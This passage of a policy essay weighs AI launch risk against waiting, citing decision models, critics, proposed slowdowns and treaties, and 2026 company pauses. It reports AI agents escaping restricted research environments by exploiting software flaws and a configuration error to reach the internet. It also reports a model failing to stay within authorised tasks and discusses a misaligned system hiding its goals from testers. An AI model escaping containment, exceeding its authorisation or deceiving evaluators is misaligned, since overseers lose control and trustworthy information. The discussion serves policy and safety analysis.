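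Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Using AI for another year is worthwhile if the extra consumption outweighs the risk. People should therefore stop using it when they value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption. They eventually reach that point because they value life more highly relative to consumption as they grow richer.

How long people run AI before stopping depends on γ, which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. Suppose they start by valuing a year of life at six times a year's consumption. If γ is 1, they run AI for 40 years, as Currie's single planner did, and end up 55 times richer after accepting a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a risk of about 4%. The economic case for taking a large risk therefore depends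 on people still caring a great deal about additional wealth once they are rich.

Longer lives change this result, because extra years do not lose their value as quickly as extra goods. If AI would raise someone's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, they would gain on average by accepting any one-off risk of death below 50%, even if they wanted no more consumption. Jones also finds that people would accept far more risk if AI reduces mortality. His model and Bostrom's agree on this because both give great weight to extending the lives of people already alive.

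In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones uses the value people place on their own lives to argue for much higher safety spending. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. Spending more than 5% of output a year for twenty years would therefore be worthwhile if it removed the risk. Real spending would remove only part of the risk, but Jones still finds that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most of the cases he studies, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

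This result matters for timing because waiting helps more when safety improves faster, and more spending may speed up that improvement. In Binder's model with a 0.1% background risk and a 10% starting risk, the best wait adds almost nothing to the chance of success if safety improves by 1% a year. If higher spending raised that rate to 10%, the best wait would add about seven percentage points. Nobody knows whether spending would have that much effect, since some safety problems may need new ideas more than additional staff. But a pause without much research is hard to justify in any of these models.

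### Objections to counting only existing people

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's 2026 paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he objects to its exclusion of future generations. He suspects that this exclusion conveniently lets Bostrom say he only worked out the implications of one moral view, while readers may take the paper as advice to hurry. Häggström's concern is understandable, because although Bostrom says the analysis implies no particular policy, he also offers a practical slogan and compares AI development to surgery without limiting the comparison to people who hold that moral view.

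When critics raised similar points on LessWrong, Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks philosophers can usefully examine the parts separately. He also conceded that he had "lamely" set aside the analysis of existential risk.

A little concern for future generations changes his results considerably. One reader reran the simplest version of the timing model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. With a starting risk of 20% and safety improving by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to eleven years. The launch risk fell from about 19% to 6%, and people could still expect to live about a thousand years.

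Whether most people have that much concern is an empirical question. Defenders of Bostrom's approach pointed to falling birth rates and to voters' reluctance to pay for climate policy. Critics replied that governments plan for nuclear waste that will outlast everyone alive. In a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, most participants did not initially judge human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed most people. More did when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. The answers seem too sensitive to the wording of the question to settle which model people would choose.

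Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures wellbeing and mostly ignores what people want. An ordinary person might refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe. Jan Kulveit similarly objected on LessWrong that people want their children to live happily and the world to continue. Bostrom answered that a grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may prefer an earlier one for hers. That is a fair reply about living relatives, but it does not cover someone who wants there to be people in 500 years.

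Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anybody launches a superintelligence. Bostrom's formula shows why that consent would be hard to get. If launch risk is falling by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live does best with a launch when the risk is about 48%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it is about 13%, but the same launch would affect them both. Bostrom acknowledges the conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, who include the old and the sick, would favour an earlier date. On LessWrong he said that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, which defends the mathematics but does not address Häggström's demand for consent.

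Using an average also hides how unevenly the gains might be shared. Bostrom says the risk can be read as the expected fraction of people who die. Under his simplest rule, it would then be acceptable to launch a system that was certain to kill 96% of the population and gave everyone else 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Few people who accept the surgery comparison would agree to that.

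Other readers pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death. A small group might control the superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The models count such people as survivors, possibly with very long lives. Including this outcome would lower the acceptable risk. Safety research that only prevented AI from killing people would not make servitude less likely.

### Whether an AI civilisation would count as a loss

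Matthew Barnett, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges longtermists who say that the value of all future generations justifies a long wait. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilisation, whereas AI systems that replaced humanity might build their own, with experiences as valuable as ours. Barnett thinks that calling such a replacement an almost total loss relies on a preference for the human species, which an impartial utilitarian should not have.

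He accepts that human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed. But he argues that if their deaths are the main loss, the benefits of AI to people alive today also deserve great weight, and speeding up looks attractive to anyone who puts the extinction risk below about 15%. He also accepts that longtermists could defend delay by showing that the AI systems would lack consciousness or have worse values, but he complains that they seldom provide evidence for either claim.

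Commenters replied that Barnett had no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one, so he could not put the burden of proof entirely on his opponents. They also thought it reasonable to care about human values in particular. Barnett answered that, given this uncertainty, the AI civilisation could also be better than ours.

Binder's model can show how much this dispute matters. If an AI takeover would preserve half the value of humanity's future, each percentage point of takeover risk counts as half a point of loss. Under that assumption, with a background risk of 0.1% and safety improving by 10% a year, the acceptable risk rises from 1% to 2%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 10% falls from 23 years to 16. The wait disappears only if the AI civilisation would preserve about 90% of the value. Barnett's argument therefore moderately weakens the longtermist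 case for delay, unless someone is confident that the successors would be nearly as good as us.

### Whether waiting keeps options open

A society can usually still launch superintelligence after waiting, but it may be unable to undo a launch. Waiting therefore has an option value, the extra benefit of being able to decide after learning more.

Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to make safe, and nobody knows which. The launch risk is 1% if it is easy and 19% if it is hard, so an immediate launch has a 90% chance of success. Ten years of research would reveal which is true without making the system safer. If it is easy, people launch. If it is hard, they spend another thirty years reducing the risk to 1%. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, this plan has about a 97% chance of success. But if people would launch after ten years whatever they learned, the chance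 is only 89%, slightly lower than if they had launched immediately.

In one version of Bostrom's model, the decision-maker learns about a system's risk by testing it. The decision-maker starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. The chance of failing each test equals the system's risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. If we ignore any safety progress before the test, one pass reduces the average estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. In one of his scenarios, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2. In another, it doubles the wait to three years and cuts the average launch risk from 15% to about 12%.

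This works only if the tests can distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its goals or abilities from the people examining it. A dangerous system would then pass as often as a safe one, and the tests would make people more confident without giving them any information about its safety.

Waiting can also reduce later options. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance explosively when the pause ends, and people will have had no practice with weaker systems. Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. Each new group of officials in charge might be neither very old nor very sick, have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades, and extend the pause again.

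Competition is a more immediate threat to the option to wait. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that standard investment theory recommends delay when a technology is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up. Tan models them as players in a race where each may lose its chance if the other moves first. Unlike an ordinary failed investment, which loses the money invested, a failed launch of superintelligence could destroy everyone, including the countries that held back.

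Suppose a careful developer could launch today at a 10% risk of catastrophe, which falls by 10% a year, while the background risk is 0.1% a year. Without rivals, it should wait 23 years. If a reckless rival has a 5% chance each year of launching first, at a 20% risk, the careful developer should wait only about three years and launch at a risk of around 7%, to prevent the more dangerous launch. If the rival sees the careful developer as the reckless one, it will hurry for the same reason, giving each more cause to fear the other. An agreement that cut the rival's yearly chance of launching to 0.5% would lengthen the careful developer's best wait to about 17 years.

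## What each position implies for the pace of AI development

An agreement with rivals is one way to gain time, but the arguments so far could support several other policies. Governments and companies could speed up AI development, build advanced AI quickly and then pause, or favour protective technologies. They could also ban superintelligence, or apply to AI the limits that post-growth economists propose.

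### Six policies

The first policy is to accelerate, with governments approving data centres and power stations faster and avoiding new limits on training. O'Neill and colleagues describe effective accelerationism, a movement whose supporters think free markets should organise a technological society and want intelligence and energy use to increase each other without limit. Faster, please! argues more cautiously that rich and technologically advanced countries can solve problems as they appear and don't need to foresee them. This is reasonable for dangers that leave a country able to respond, but a country could not recover from an existential catastrophe and try again. The newsletter also lists policies from Aschenbrenner, including tighter security at AI laboratories and a non-proliferation regime, so accelerating need not mean removing every control.

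A second policy is Bostrom's advice to reach superintelligence quickly and then pause before deploying it widely. In one of his examples, the best pause lasts about 16 months. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that paused alone for 16 months would lose its lead long before the pause ended. It might still be able to pause for the first four months, which in Bostrom's scenario cut the risk from 20% to 14%. To get the rest of the benefit, it would need its rivals to pause too.

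Differential technology development would change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed it in 2002, and Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it in a 2022 paper. They point out that a new technology can lower risk by making a dangerous one safer, by defending people against it, or by replacing it, as solar power replaces coal. Research funders can act on this without banning anything, for example by funding vaccines against whole families of viruses before funding experiments that make viruses spread more easily.

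Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related programme called d/acc in 2023. The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. He wants faster progress on things like clean indoor air and secure software, which protect people without giving a central authority more power. In a 2025 follow-up, he added a fallback in case defence and legal liability prove too weak. AI chips would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies to keep running, and withholding that authorisation could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Each authorisation would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use the system to favour one country.

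Coordinated slowing would let developers keep improving AI but make them wait for safety work to catch up. Its best-known advocate in the industry is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower progress in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before continuing.

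*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, under these principles, regulators could block the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Amodei's essay proposes no values for the capability thresholds.

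The waiting period would delay progress by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, so that a company can build the next one in 120 days. If the company has to use the old model for the first 90 days, it does only 45 days' worth of that work in that time, and the next model takes 165 days, which is 45 more than it would have taken without the wait.

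Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a different kind of threshold. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that he wants laboratories to agree on a limit for how accurately a model can predict the next piece of text. They would not exceed it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Laboratories could measure this accuracy for any language model, but Pachocki concedes that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. He has not named a first limit.

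Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that stops work on superintelligence. In their book, they suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. By a rough calculation based on outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, training it on eight such chips would take about two centuries. They would also ban publishing research on more efficient methods, and would accept military strikes on a data centre as a last resort if the host government refused to comply.

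O'Neill and colleagues propose a compute budget, which would restrict how much computation AI could use, and a resource cap, which would fix the total energy or materials available to data centres. They suggest high taxes on environmental damage as an alternative, though a rich company could pay the tax and carry on. They favour limits on resources because of the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. If a new chip halves the energy needed for each query but people send three times as many queries, total energy use rises by half.

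An energy cap would do more to limit AI's environmental damage than its existential risk. Suppose chips do twice as much computation per unit of energy every two years, and every year better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability. Under a fixed energy cap, developers could still multiply their effective computing power by about 2.8 each year. To prevent that growth, an energy cap would have to shrink even faster than a cap on computation.

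The rest of the post-growth programme concerns ownership and livelihoods. It would make laboratories non-profit or international and use citizens' assemblies to help decide what AI is for. Governments could use the gains from automation to guarantee people jobs in fields such as mental health support and environmental restoration. People might find it easier to vote for limits on AI if a job guarantee made their income less dependent on growth, though the guarantee would not make a superintelligence safer.

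| Policy | What it would change | Factual beliefs it needs | What would show it to be mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Faster construction and fewer limits on training | Background risk is high, and haste adds little to the risk from AI | Serious incidents grow worse as development speeds up, or defences arrive after the dangers they address |
| Reach capability fast, then pause | No delay before the first superintelligence, but a delay before wide use | Researchers learn much faster from the real system, can contain it, and have time before rivals catch up | Models deceive their testers or escape, or rivals overtake during the pause |
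| Differential technology development | Protective technologies arrive earlier and dangerous ones later | People can tell the two apart in advance, and funding can change their order | Attackers gain more than defenders from the funded tools, or general AI arrives before the tools do |
| Coordinated slowing | Developers wait at agreed points for safety work | Safety research makes good use of the time, and outsiders can check compliance | Extra time brings no measurable gain in safety, or developers outside the agreement take the lead |
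| Treaty halting superintelligence | No country trains systems above a strict limit | Building superintelligence soon would probably be catastrophic, and governments can detect violations | Researchers find a reliable way to make such systems safe, or secret projects evade inspection |
| Post-growth limits | Caps on computation and resources, public or non-profit ownership, tools before agents | Commercial growth causes much of the danger, and state rivalry would not replace it | Public and non-profit laboratories cut safety as much as companies do, or dangerous systems fit within the caps |

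Several of these policies are compatible. A government could fund air filtration, require checkpoints for frontier models and put its largest laboratory under public ownership at the same time. The conflicts are between accelerating AI development and slowing it in any way, and between a halt that ends once the technology is safe enough and a permanent one.

### Whether rivals would continue

If one country slows down, its rivals may take the lead, especially if they can advance without its help. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies closely. Chinese companies train models on the output of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, so they would have less to copy if American companies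 slowed down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore suggests starting with American regulation and expanding it into an international agreement later.

ChinaTalk argues that if American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries might hardly change. Limits on computing power would probably shrink the lead more. O'Neill and colleagues report that the computation used to train frontier models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. On that trend, a company that halved its computing power would fall back by five or six months, which is most of the American lead, though Chinese companies would slow down somewhat too. ChinaTalk expects such limits to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

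These estimates support a limited slowdown, but they don't show that one country could safely stop for years. If American companies halted, Chinese companies would eventually match the last American model and could then surpass it. A long halt would need China's agreement or much stronger control over the chips China can get.

Fear of rivals is also only one of the reasons people give against a pause. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if every country joined the pause. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* asks whether he would then support an indefinite pause. His answer would show how much of the disagreement is about China and how much is about whether AI can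 be made safe.

### Unused computing power and a sudden jump

If companies kept buying chips during a halt, they could start training a far larger model on the day it ended. If the computation used to train frontier models had kept doubling every five and a half months, it would have grown about twentyfold over a two-year halt. Companies might then make that increase all at once, without any practice on models of intermediate size.

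Several things would reduce the jump. Companies would probably order fewer chips if they could not train with them, though they would still want some to run existing models. An agreement could limit chip production as well as training. Governments could also lift the limit gradually. If they let the largest permitted training run double every six months after the halt, developers would need a little over two years to close a twentyfold gap.

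The jump is most dangerous if the halt collapses, because nobody would then be enforcing the gradual return. A government that doubts an agreement will last has reason to prefer a milder slowdown it can sustain. Better algorithms are another problem, because researchers could develop them on small computers during the halt and apply them all when it ended.

### Intrusive enforcement

If the world had 20 million AI chips and inspectors found 98.5% of them, the share predicted in the Plan A proposal, about 300,000 would still be missing. A single site with that many chips might need around 400 megawatts of power, which would be very hard to hide. Owners could scatter the chips across ordinary buildings, but training one large model on them would then be much harder.

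A ban gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a system that takes 10,000 chips to train today will take about ten chips a decade from now. Enforcing a ban for decades would eventually require monitoring small offices and controlling research, while a slowdown of a few years would mostly require access to a handful of companies and their data centres.

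The need for permanent surveillance is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but a superintelligent protector that monitored every laboratory would be intrusive too. People who fear such surveillance therefore have reason to worry about both policies, and to want any halt to have an end date and oversight by independent courts.

### Tools that defenders need

A ban on training new frontier models could leave existing models in use, so hospitals and software companies could keep their current defences. But they would lose future improvements, while criminals and secret state programmes might keep advancing.

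OpenAI's security work shows what could be lost if AI development slowed. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and used these and other weaknesses to reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the problems and told the software's maintainers about them. Human testers might have found the same flaws, but probably more slowly.

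Lawmakers could exempt defensive work, as Amodei's waiting period exempts safety research. But a program that looks for flaws to repair does nearly the same work as one that looks for flaws to exploit. Inspectors would have to check how people used a model, because they could not identify defensive work from its abilities alone. The exemption would be easier to write for a pathogen detector or a telescope program, which is another reason to develop separate tools for those jobs.

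### Whether a pause and degrowth are impossible for the same reason

People often argue that an AI pause is impossible for the same reasons others give against degrowth. They say that the benefits of continuing are large, anyone who stops first falls behind, and nobody can make everyone else stop. Some people find it inconsistent that many longtermists resist this argument about AI but accept it about the economy.

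The arguments for an AI pause and for degrowth have the same form, but the premises of one could be true and those of the other false. A few companies build frontier AI, and they depend on a few chip manufacturers. Degrowth in rich countries would change the work, pensions and public services of about a billion people, many of whom would be asked to give up things they already have. An AI pause would mostly deprive investors and customers of gains they expect later. It could also end after a year, while post-growth economists want a lasting change.

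Degrowth is easier than an AI pause in one respect, because a country can reduce its use of energy and materials without waiting for its neighbours. It may lose influence, but its neighbours' continued growth does not threaten it with sudden destruction, as a rival's superintelligence might. An AI pause therefore needs more agreement between hostile governments, although it needs less change from ordinary people.

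Post-growth writers also have a consistency problem. If growth pressure is too strong for any government to restrain a few AI companies, it is hard to see how governments could restrain the whole economy. If democratic politics could end the pursuit of growth, it could presumably limit those companies first. Someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years should therefore not wait for a post-growth economy before seeking limits on AI.

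### What the companies did in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to start slowing down.

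OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had broken into four other services. OpenAI wrote that it immediately stopped some uses of its frontier models in research clusters, and that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold after those two weeks. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

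Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, except that no formal agreement required anyone to slow down.

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Eight days later, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training its most capable models. At the end of the month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

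The second pause in training lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company now bars internet access during frontier training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that METR and Redwood Research had just found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, so the repairs made before training resumed had not fixed every weakness.

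Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence about voluntary slowing because the company said no incident had caused it. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety progress was not good enough by then. Diario TI reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

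Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. The company also released new models on 9 November, so it kept earning money from new products. But its prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, though outsiders can't tell how much it cost.

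Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcome slower development.

The delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. WPXI reports that METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace continued for a year and Anthropic lost six weeks of it, the company would still make as much progress as it would have made in about 21 months at the old rate.

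Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. He imagines six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and extreme capabilities, which would bring the total wait to 84 days. If each new model only doubles the speed of research, the real delay would be about half that, because work would continue with the previous model.

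Outside checks have been imperfect too. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praises Anthropic and OpenAI for promising independent evaluators the same access as employees, but reports that the companies have not fully provided it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Full access would be harder to secure under a treaty between governments, since each side would also have military secrets to protect.

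These events show that a leading company can stop valuable work for safety. They are much weaker evidence that one could sustain a long halt, since no company has yet stopped for a year while a competitor took its customers. OpenAI's pauses were short responses to its own failures, and both companies decided for themselves when they had done enough.

### What the governments did

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally binding and sets no limit on capabilities. If the auditors get real access, it could make a later slowdown easier to verify.

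The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, in which the Americans call the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control.

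Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen in November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, a position far from the administration's.

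The incident channel could be useful even if neither country slows down. If an escaped AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid from an American data centre, a quick warning might persuade China that the American government had not ordered the attack. But it can't be used to verify a halt, because inspectors would need access to data centres, which neither government has publicly offered.

### What a society that stopped AI would still have to do

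On Ord's figures, a society that halted AI for 50 years would face about a 3.8% chance of existential catastrophe from other causes. If building superintelligence today would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, the halt would improve humanity's prospects only if it reduced that risk to below about 6.5%. If better defences halved the risk from other causes, reducing the AI risk to just over 8% would be enough. Spending on vaccines and treaties therefore also strengthens the case for waiting.

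Pandemics would deserve most of the money. Engineered pathogens account for more than a third of Ord's estimate of non-AI risk, so halving the danger from them would cut that total by nearly a fifth. A government could monitor sewage in major cities, store protective masks, keep spare vaccine factories ready and require every DNA supplier to screen its orders. Halting AI development might also help a little, because new models would no longer make pathogens easier to design.

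The other known hazards matter less on these numbers, but some remedies are cheap or overdue. The United States and Russia could replace their expired nuclear treaty and take missiles off alert. Space agencies could keep an asteroid-deflection spacecraft ready to launch, and governments could store food for years of poor harvests.

More than half of the non-AI risk in Ord's estimates comes from unforeseen dangers and other human-made ones, so the society would also need scientists with the money to look for new threats and the authority to warn about them early. It would need to review the halt too. If a new danger appeared that only more capable AI seemed able to counter, people would have to judge whether the danger was worse than restarting AI development. They would judge better if safety research had continued during the halt.
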